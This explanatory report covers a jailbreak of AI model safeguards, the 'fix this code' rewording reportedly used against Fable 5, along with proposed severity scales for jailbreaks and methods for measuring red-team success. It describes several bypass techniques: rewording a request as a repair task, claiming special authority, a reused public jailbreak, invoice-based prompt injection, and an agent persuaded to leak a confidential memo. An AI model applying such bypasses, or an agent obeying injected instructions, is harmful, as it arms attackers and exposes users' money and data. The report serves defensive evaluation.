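All 39 flaws were known, and the Windows flaws became public after every tested model's training cutoff. The two models look fairly similar at causing crashes but very different at writing exploits. Each Windows exploit cost about $2,000 in computing charges. Using one in a real campaign would take more work, such as finding targets and avoiding detection.

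Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in presenting Mythos as exceptional, but Mythos also stood out on an outside benchmark. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and checked the results Anthropic sent them. Cheng and colleagues report that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could use them to run arbitrary code with the standard setup, which it did with 21 flaws. One other model did so with two flaws, using its developer's private tools. Astra later scored 100%, so the advantage Mythos had in the spring was temporary.

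Whether a flaw is known therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to exploit. Xiao and colleagues published their results on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic already had evidence that known flaws are enough to distinguish Mythos from weaker models. That makes its use of "known" in its statement four days later less reassuring than it sounds.

Anthropic's argument about the exploit demonstration is stronger. Eight other models could produce the demonstration, so attackers probably gained little or nothing from the outputs in the Amazon report. But attackers can use the same bypass on other code, and the comparison doesn't rule out that "fix this code" could have drawn out the exploits that only Mythos could write.

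The danger from AI-found flaws also appears to have been modest so far. Garrity traced 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI help, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), close to the rate for all flaws. But defenders found and disclosed most of the 1,061, so the figures suggest only that responsible disclosure of AI-found flaws hasn't caused a wave of attacks. They are much weaker evidence of what attackers could do with a bypassed Fable.

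### A test that would decide the question

Finding out whether the bypass was dangerous would require trying it on tasks that weaker models fail. An experiment could give a set of easy flaws and a set of hard ones to a weaker public model, to Fable 5 with the bypass, and to Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's classifiers.

Mowshowitz's proposed experiment did not include easy flaws or a run with Mythos. Adding both would make a failure easier to interpret. If the bypassed Fable missed even the easy flaws, the setup would probably be at fault. If Mythos also missed the hard flaws, those flaws would be too hard to use as a test of the safeguards.

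The numbers in this table are invented to show how the results would differ.

| Flaws found, out of 20 (invented) | Weaker public model | Fable 5 with the bypass | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Hard flaws, if the safeguards hold | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Hard flaws, if the safeguards fail | 1 | 12 | 12 |

The share of Mythos's extra ability that the bypass unlocks is (b − w) / (m − w), where w, b and m are the scores of the weaker model, the bypassed model and Mythos on the hard flaws. With w = 1 and m = 12, the share is 0 if the safeguards hold (b = 1) and 1 if they fail (b = 12). A score of 6 for the bypassed model would give 5/11, meaning the safeguards reduced the danger by about half.

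All three models find nearly all of the easy flaws, so results on those flaws can't show which of these outcomes occurred. Going by Anthropic's description, Amazon's result belongs in the easy-flaw row of the table. It is equally compatible with safeguards that hold on hard flaws and with safeguards that fail completely.

Twenty hard flaws would be enough to detect a complete failure. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 1 flaw found against 12 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. A reassuring result would be less conclusive, because a model that found 1 flaw in 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 22% at the 95% confidence level. A developer who wanted to rule out a partial failure would need to test on more flaws.

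Experts could plant the hard flaws, or the testers could use real ones that became public after the models' training data ended. The testers should not choose flaws only because the weaker model missed them, since some of those misses would be bad luck and the weaker model would look worse than it is. They should supply whole programs, because handing over only the relevant function removes most of the difficulty, and include repaired versions to count false alarms. They should also score finding and exploiting flaws separately, since the gap between models can be small in one and large in the other.

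Testers should give each model many runs and the same amount of computing, and they should check why runs fail. In Erdem's study, 91 calls to Claude failed, and an early draft classified them as safety refusals. The logs later showed that Anthropic's servers had been overloaded. In a test of safeguards, that mistake would make a model look safer than it is.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave their prompts to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, so they had suitable models, but only easy tasks if Anthropic is right about the flaws. Xiao and colleagues tested a weaker model and Mythos Preview on hard tasks, but did not test a bypassed Fable. The closest existing result is the Firefox exploit that Trajectory Labs got from a model behind Fable's launch safeguards. The firm used a different technique, so its result shows that the safeguards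 could fail on a hard task, but not that Amazon's technique would make them fail.

In June, the experiment would probably have taken days and cost tens of thousands of dollars once someone had prepared the flaws and the grading software. Mythos Preview produced its eight Firefox exploits in roughly 12 hours, and its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total. Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks reviewing the Amazon report while Fable was offline, but neither has published a result of this kind. Anthropic has since replaced the classifier, so only Anthropic could now run the test on the earlier safeguards.

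### What the result means for each party

Without that experiment, the same finding can count as a success for the red team and a failure for the developer. A red team succeeds when it finds a weakness, even if the weakness turns out to be harmless. The developer may be glad to hear of the problem from a business partner before a criminal exploits it, but may still have to explain why a change of wording was enough to bypass the safeguard.

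The regulator's position is the hardest because it may have to act before anyone knows whether a bypass works on hard flaws or only on easy ones. Attackers may get Mythos-level help if the regulator waits and the bypass works on hard flaws, while defenders needlessly lose a useful tool if it acts and the bypass works only on easy ones. A short deadline for testing the bypass on hard flaws would limit both harms.

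| Party | What counts as success | What counts as failure or remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Fable refused the direct request for a security review, and no reported output required Mythos-level skill | The same search got through as a repair request, and nobody has published a test of the technique on hard flaws |
| Red team | It found a weakness and described it well enough for the developer to respond | Its choice of code could not show how far the bypass reaches |
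| Attacker | Would gain much if the technique also works on flaws that weaker models can't find or exploit | Gains little from the reported outputs, which other models can reproduce |
| Developer | It learned of the weakness from researchers and could compare the outputs with those of other models | It showed that these outputs were harmless, but not that the technique was |
| Regulator | It had good reason to demand a quick test on hard flaws | The finding alone establishes neither a national security threat nor the absence of one |

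## Scoring how serious a bypass is

In June 2026, Anthropic, the government and outside experts had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) on 30 June and published a fuller draft in the first days of July, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

Anthropic took the idea of a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that jailbreaks, like software flaws, need a scale because nobody will ever get rid of them all. It cites a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Since developers can't fix every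 jailbreak, they have to decide which ones to fix first.

### How the scale works

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability indicate how soon real attacks could follow.

| Axis | Question | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
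| Breadth | On how many offensive tasks does the technique work? | A single vulnerability, which scores 0 | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try, with the model doing most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; scores 0 | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

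Capability gain is the hacking skill a jailbreak adds, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but produces expert exploits would score high on gain and low on ease.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the company's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, an old attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

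If capability gain is zero, the total is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Otherwise, the total is the sum of the four scores in the table.

Anthropic also lets the assessor raise the computed level but never lower it. The assessor might raise it because a single output is very dangerous (such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software), because no fix is possible in the near term, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings.

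Under the upward-only rule, an assessor can raise the level when the rubric understates the danger, but Anthropic provides no way to lower it when the rubric overstates the danger. That can easily happen when the scores are added. A jailbreak that barely helps an attacker could reach the same total as a very powerful one if it is public and works on the first try.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

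Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that the capability-gain score depends on the date. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Even a technique that found only Log4Shell, and so scored 0 for breadth, could have been given a high severity level, because the flaw was new, critical and present in a lot of software.

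A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today provides zero capability gain, so its level is CJS-0. Only the baseline, meaning what an attacker can do without the jailbreak, has changed.

A CJS level is therefore valid only for a particular date, and an assessor may need to revise it once scanners catch up. The rule against lowering a level can apply only within one assessment, because otherwise Log4Shell could never have dropped to zero.

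The example covers only finding a flaw, so it doesn't apply to every task that involves a known one. A jailbreak that unlocked the exploit-writing skill Mythos Preview showed in the Firefox and Windows tests could score well above zero for capability gain, even if every flaw already had a CVE number.

### The Fable 5 finding, axis by axis

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding scores 0 for capability gain, because weaker models found the same flaws and could write the same exploit. Scoring stops at that 0, so the finding is rated CJS-0.

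A stricter assessor might score capability gain as 1. Anthropic didn't report how often the weaker models succeeded, so Fable may have been more reliable, which would save an attacker some work. According to Mitchell, a technique can count as severe under the framework if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. The public evidence is consistent with a score of 1 but doesn't establish it.

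With a capability gain score of 1, the other axes also count. Breadth is above zero because the technique exposed more than one flaw. It is probably not very high, since nothing in the public accounts suggests the technique worked for ransomware or breaking into networks.

Ease of weaponization is harder to score. Typing "fix this code" took no special skill, which suggests a high score. But the result was a repaired file rather than an attack, and according to Moussouris, the researchers needed several manual steps just to produce test scripts.

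Anthropic's guidance on discoverability at first supported both the lowest score and the highest. Amazon is a trusted reporter and kept its paper confidential, which suggested a 0. But programmers ask models to fix code every day, so the technique was easy enough to find that it could be treated as public, which suggested the highest score. Since the press reported the wording in mid-June, only the highest score has made sense.

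Raising capability gain from 0 to 1 therefore adds much more than one point to the total, because the scores for breadth, ease and discoverability are then counted too. The finding would move from informational to low or perhaps higher, depending mainly on how the assessor scored ease and breadth. The jump is largest for jailbreaks that are broad, easy and public, so a small disagreement about their capability gain can decide whether anyone treats the finding as urgent.

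The assessor could then consider raising the level further, because Anthropic's draft makes a jailbreak a candidate for a higher level if it exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. In a passage Willison quotes, Moussouris says the capability behind the Amazon result "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". She meant this as a defence of Fable, but it also suggests that the capability is fundamental. On the time needed to patch, Anthropic can reply that it had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks.

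It's unclear whether an assessor can raise a level after a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring. Anthropic writes that the scoring "stops here", but also that the final level may be higher than the computed one. Anthropic should clarify this, because a jailbreak that adds no capability by itself might still be dangerous when combined with another.

### The CNAS axes

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic outlined CJS. Three have close equivalents in Anthropic's draft.

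| CNAS axis | What it covers | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth, within cybersecurity |
| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or long tasks as an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, from already available to severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
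| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is a useful addition. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked better on single questions than on long tasks. An assessor using the CNAS axes would record that difference directly, while one using CJS would have to fit it into ease of weaponization, where a jailbreak scores higher if the model does more of the work. The CNAS axes also apply to biology and chemistry, whereas CJS covers only cybersecurity.

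Anthropic's draft covers effort and reliability better. A jailbreak that works on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that needs a hundred tries, and Anthropic tells assessors to score this difference. CNAS has no separate axis for it, although a technique that few people can get to work would score lower on diffusion.

CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a total, so a low rating on one doesn't cancel the others. The Amazon finding would rate low for unlocks, limited for universality and high for diffusion. An official reading those ratings would learn that the trick had produced little of value, which is all a CJS-0 rating shows, but also that it had got past the safeguards and that anyone could use it.

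A single level is easier to tie to a response. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS says only that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, and lists options from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access. It also suggests helping likely targets improve their security, which could reduce the harm even if the jailbreak still worked.

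Neither proposal accounts for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. The CVSS base score has a similar gap. The US agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and has adopted a decision method based on more of the context.

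The gap is wider for indirect prompt injection. The attacker in the Grok attack wanted private data and didn't need the model to teach them anything about hacking. An assessor who used CJS might score capability gain as zero and stop there, even though the user would have lost their data. CJS is a scale for jailbreaks, so a company that runs agents needs another way to rate injections.

### Developers rating their own failures

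Anthropic helped write a scale that people may use to judge its own safeguards, just after a dispute in which a low rating would have helped it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own systems for scoring vulnerabilities, and would prefer a neutral body, ideally OWASP. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is at version 0.8 and covers AI flaws more broadly. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

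In Anthropic's favour, it published the draft, asked for criticism and worked on it with Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass. A developer also can't argue a computed level down. But this protection is weak, because the developer can get the same result by scoring capability gain as zero at the start. Whoever scores that axis has most of the control over the level, and in June the only published comparison with other models came from Anthropic.

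The companies have since moved towards a joint standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members, according to its executive director's congressional testimony (Meserole, 2026), are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because six companies are involved, no single one can easily adjust the scale to suit its latest incident, but all six would benefit from a lenient scale.

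CNAS would have the government rate how serious a bypass is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attacks and test them on models from across the industry. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but a government that has just taken a model offline also has a reason to rate the jailbreak as serious.

Outside researchers could check the ratings if they had a dependable way to submit findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in August, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, that researchers lack a safe and reliable one. Anthropic opened a programme for Fable 5 on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne in July, but it reviews the submissions itself and doesn't appear to have published any results. Publishing the reports with their scores would let independent assessors check whether they reach the same levels.

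### A baseline that rises with every model

Capability gain is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbreak and what they can do without it. If all models improve, that difference can shrink while attackers become more dangerous. Suppose an attacker's ability, in invented units, is 6 without a jailbreak and 10 with it. A year later, the figures are 19 and 20. The gain has dropped from 4 to 1, so the jailbreak gets a lower rating, even though the attacker can now do more than three times as much without it.

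The baseline has changed since June. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but CAISI had separately described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. An assessor who includes GLM-5.3 in the baseline will find that some jailbreaks of Fable add less capability than they would have in June.

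Anthropic can reply that a scale for setting priorities ought to work this way. If anyone can already get an exploit from GLM-5.3, stopping Fable from writing the same exploit protects few people and may inconvenience defenders. That is a good argument about a single patch by a single developer, but it works less well for the industry as a whole. Suppose two equally capable models each have a known jailbreak, and no other tool can match them. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero when measured against the other, so neither developer has an urgent reason to fix its own, even though attackers would lose the capability if both did.

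Anthropic counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as part of the baseline, but doesn't specify whether other companies' models count with their safeguards working or bypassed. If bypassed models count, the developers with the weakest safeguards lower the ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

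A fixed standard would avoid the drift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme uses to rank jailbreak tactics. For a question about a biological weapon, 0DIN checks the answer against a fixed list of indicators, regardless of what other models can do. The drawback is that an answer full of information available in any university library could get a high score.

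Before CJS, the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called this problem, the "baselining challenge," an open question. Assessors could reduce it by reporting two results for each jailbreak. The gain over tools available today would help a developer set priorities, and the gain over what would remain if every developer fixed its known jailbreaks would show what the industry could achieve by acting together.

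### Rating a jailbreak in a hurry

Capability gain is the most important score and the slowest to measure. In an afternoon, a tester can count how many attempts a jailbreak needs, but measuring capability gain requires running other models many times on the same tasks, and ideally on harder ones too. In June that took Anthropic more than two weeks, while officials wanted a decision within hours.

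An assessor can issue a provisional rating and correct it later, but the upward-only rule makes it tempting to start low. The level can go up if an initial gain score of 0 proves too low, but if the assessor starts with a 3 and tests later show no gain, Anthropic's wording seems to prevent the level from coming down, unless redoing the calculation counts as a new assessment. Anthropic has also tied its fastest response to when it confirms the severity, so a slow measurement would delay that response.

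A range of possible scores, with a deadline for narrowing it, would give officials more information. In June, an assessor could have rated the Amazon bypass somewhere between CJS-0 and CJS-3 and promised results from harder tests within a few days. The government could then have decided whether a possible CJS-3 rating justified a short suspension.

### When a jailbreak rated zero is still a warning

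A jailbreak can produce nothing dangerous and still show attackers where a safeguard is weak. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. It automates the search for a jailbreak using only the model's outward responses. If a safeguard blocks every attempt, the attacker doesn't learn how close any of them came. The search therefore depends on attempts that get through, even if they are useless in themselves. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, although CNAS doesn't say whether it used this method.

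Anthropic's draft partly allows for this, because an assessor can raise the level of a jailbreak that combines dangerously with other open findings. But the assessor has to know about those findings, and a more serious attack may not exist yet when the first report arrives.

A practical argument for setting such reports aside anyway is that harmless jailbreaks are common, and a team that treated each one as an emergency would have less time for the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives this view some support. Its only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was one of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model without permission. However, the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of that period, and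 Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected.

Under the CNAS proposal, officials would reproduce variants of each reported attack as well as the original. For the Amazon bypass, they would have tried other repair requests, ideally on code with flaws that weaker models can't find. If none of the variants produced anything new, the assessor could close the report with a score of zero with much more confidence.

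## When a red-team tool reproduces known attacks on a model

The second sense of "known vulnerability" is a weakness of the model itself, such as a published jailbreak. Many red-team tools start from a library of such attacks, send each one to the model under test, and count how many work. Whether 30 successes out of 200 is a good result depends on why someone ran the tool.

### Three reasons to run an old attack

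Testers may check that the tool works by aiming an old attack at a model they know is vulnerable to it, as a positive control. If the attack succeeds, this shows that the tool can deliver a prompt and recognise a forbidden answer.

A developer may want to check that a known vulnerability is fixed, as OpenAI does with its regression tests on Astra. If the old attack succeeds, the model is not protected against it.

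A red team may also want to find new vulnerabilities, and a known attack that works again doesn't count as one. Finding one requires people or programs that invent attacks, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

| Purpose | If the old attack works | If the old attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check the tool on a vulnerable model | The tool works | The tool or its grader is probably broken |
| Check that an old hole is closed | The hole is still open | The hole may be closed, if the tool works |
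| Find new holes | No discovery | No discovery |

One run on a new model can't test both the tool and the model's defenses. If every old attack fails, either the developer has fixed the vulnerabilities or the tool is broken. The testers can't tell which until they also run the tool on a model that should be vulnerable to those attacks.

### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

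They then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro in 100% of cases and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time. One claimed special authority for the user and took about 45 minutes to develop. The other made it look as if the model had begun its answer by finding the request safe, and took about 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed.

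The result shows that DeepSeek clearly failed to close a known vulnerability. The jailbreak was public, it targeted the company's own previous model, and testing it would have taken fifteen minutes. Refusal training had taught the model to recognise harmful requests made directly, but not those placed inside a known jailbreak prompt. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own API, so any filters the company ran there also failed.

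The public jailbreak was not a new technique, but testing revealed that it worked on V4-Pro, which matters more to that model's users than the technique's age. The perfect score on direct requests gave developers almost no information about how the model would behave under attack.

DeepSeek can still add filters to its own service. But as Struppek and colleagues point out, nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded, so a fixed text that works on them will keep working.

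### Defences that had passed their own tests

If V4-Pro had resisted the old jailbreak, that would have been weak evidence of safety. The best demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but they had generally tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

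Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the particular defence. Each attack repeats a loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each comes to success, and using the promising ones to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways. The first uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for progress. The third has a language model repeatedly mutate the best attacks found so far. In the fourth, people write and refine the attacks.

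| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra text in the prompt marks what to trust, repeats the user's task or discourages harmful answers | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | The model trains on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors (4) | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
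| Secret checks (2) | A hidden test reveals whether an injection has taken control | One failed in every case; the other failed 76% of the time, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark. One of the training defences had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, and the adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%.

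Nasr and colleagues tested human attacks in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. The human figure counts a challenge as beaten if anyone in the contest beat it, so it is weak evidence of how a typical attacker would do.

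Testing a defence on a fixed list of attacks is misleading because designers often build the defence from the same kind of attacks. A good score may show only that the defence recognises those attacks.

These success rates don't transfer to a deployed model like Fable 5. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, gave the attackers large computing budgets. Against the detectors, they also let the attack program read the detector's confidence score, which a company would normally hide. Most of the defences were research prototypes, and safeguards like Fable's did far better in their own public contest. The 12 broken defences still show that a low success rate for old attacks is compatible with almost no protection. Nasr and colleagues do see some value in detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attackers.

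### One round against fifteen

An adaptive attack can also be as simple as trying again after reading the refusal. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this helps in a benchmark for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They wrote 21 scenarios, each with a task for the defending model and an automatic check for a security failure. In one, the model must keep a password secret. In another, it assesses a scientific paper, and the attacker can insert forged reviewer scores into the authors' reply.

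Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier answers. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, like a chatbot whose user opens a new conversation each time.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
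| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, but shows the same pattern. All three models would have looked almost perfectly secure in a test that stopped after one message, and the success rates were still rising at round 15.

Part of the increase comes from having more tries. If an attack has a 1% chance in each round, 15 independent rounds give a 14% chance of at least one success, which is close to Gemini's result. To separate learning from persistence, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller test on three scenarios and gave every attacker 15 tries. Attackers who could read their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those without that history won none. The gap is too large to be luck, although the test covered few scenarios.

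Memory also helps the defender. In another small test, letting the defender remember the conversation cut successful attacks from 57% to 31%. An attacker who can open new sessions avoids this defense.

Jain and colleagues also replayed old attacks, as a developer would to check that a vulnerability is fixed. They sent the exact messages from 62 successful contests again, three times to each of the three models. The attacks worked in only 67% of trials on the model that had originally failed, even though it had not been patched, and in 12% of trials on the other two models.

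If a developer replays an attack once after a patch and the model refuses, the refusal may be due to chance. An attack that works two times out of three will fail a third of the time even if the patch did nothing, and it will fail three times in a row about 4% of the time. Some attacks are less reliable than that, so a careful developer measures the success rate before the patch and repeats the test afterward enough times to detect a drop.

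The DeepSeek result is more striking given the 12% figure, because most of the replayed attacks didn't carry over to another company's model, while the jailbreak for V3.2 worked every time on its successor. Old attacks on a developer's earlier models are probably a better place to start testing than a general collection.

### How to read an attack success rate

The rates above are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid for this reason. To compare them, a reader needs to know the goal of the attacks, how many tries each success took, and who or what judged the answers.

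The number of tries can change a success rate the most. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Chance per try | 15 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a flawed comparison between two jailbreak methods. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on Meta's Llama 2, against 31% for an established one. But they generated 392 answers to each harmful request with their method and counted a success if the best-scoring answer was harmful, while the established method produced only one answer per request. The figures don't show which method is better, because the established method might also have reached 89% with 392 answers per request.

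Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2. They sampled 50 answers to each request with the model's randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of tries, although a different judge scored the answers. Much of the apparent success of jailbreak techniques may therefore come from repetition.

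A test in which every attack fails only puts an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent tries and all of them fail. If each try had a 1% chance of success, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence level the tester can't rule out a success rate of about 1%. An attacker with that success rate would more likely than not succeed at least once in 100 tries. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without a success.

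The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to work, which is often false. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. After 100 tries per request, an attacker would succeed on about 63% of the requests in the first case and 1% in the second. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating each request and reporting its results separately.

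The goal matters because some requests labeled "harmful" are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. A high success rate on such requests shows mainly that the model answers harmless questions.

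An average over many goals can also hide a serious weakness. In a larger run of two scenarios from Jain and colleagues, Opus revealed the secret password in 38 of 60 contests and Gemini in 12. In the scenario with forged reviewer scores, Opus never failed and Gemini failed in 47 of 60. A company that stores passwords in its prompts would learn more from the password results than from either model's overall rate.

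The judge also makes errors. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is ta + f(1 − a). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successes on one system and to count failures as successes on the other.

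False successes matter most when attacks rarely work. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals as successful attacks, a model that never fails will appear to fail 2% of the time. Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the judge. Nasr and colleagues describe an attack program that raised its score by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, which had nothing to do with beating the defence. They checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

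Some testers avoid choosing a number of tries by measuring what an attack costs. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier than a percentage to compare with a real attacker's budget, but it still depends on the testers' skill, since another team might find a cheaper attack.

### What a red-teaming service should count as success

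Commercial automated red-teaming services often supply their own judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such services against a stricter standard. It used ten working applications built around AI agents, including a coding assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant, and defined 46 scenarios, each with a security rule, a goal for the attacker and limits on what the attacker can reach.

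A service succeeds only if a separate program finds evidence that the agent broke the rule. For a data leak to count, protected information must have reached someone who wasn't allowed to have it. An agent's statement that it has sent the data isn't enough, and neither is the service's own report of success.

In the banking scenario, one of the services hid instructions in an invoice. The assistant chose the attacker as the payment recipient, then asked the user to confirm, and the test ended there. Zhou and colleagues count this attack as a failure because no money moved. A looser judge could reasonably have counted it as a success, since the model had followed the attacker's instructions. The useful finding for the bank is that the model failed, leaving only the confirmation step to stop the payment.

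In another scenario, a workplace agent at first refused to fetch a confidential memo. After several more messages, it took the attacker's word that they had permission, got the memo from a second agent and posted its contents to a group. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded the agent as safe.

Each service ran every scenario three times. PyRIT, one of the open-source tools that NIST lists, succeeded in 25.4% of its runs, as did Dreadnode and Promptfoo, while DeepTeam succeeded in 21.0%. No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, a smart home and a tool for managing servers.

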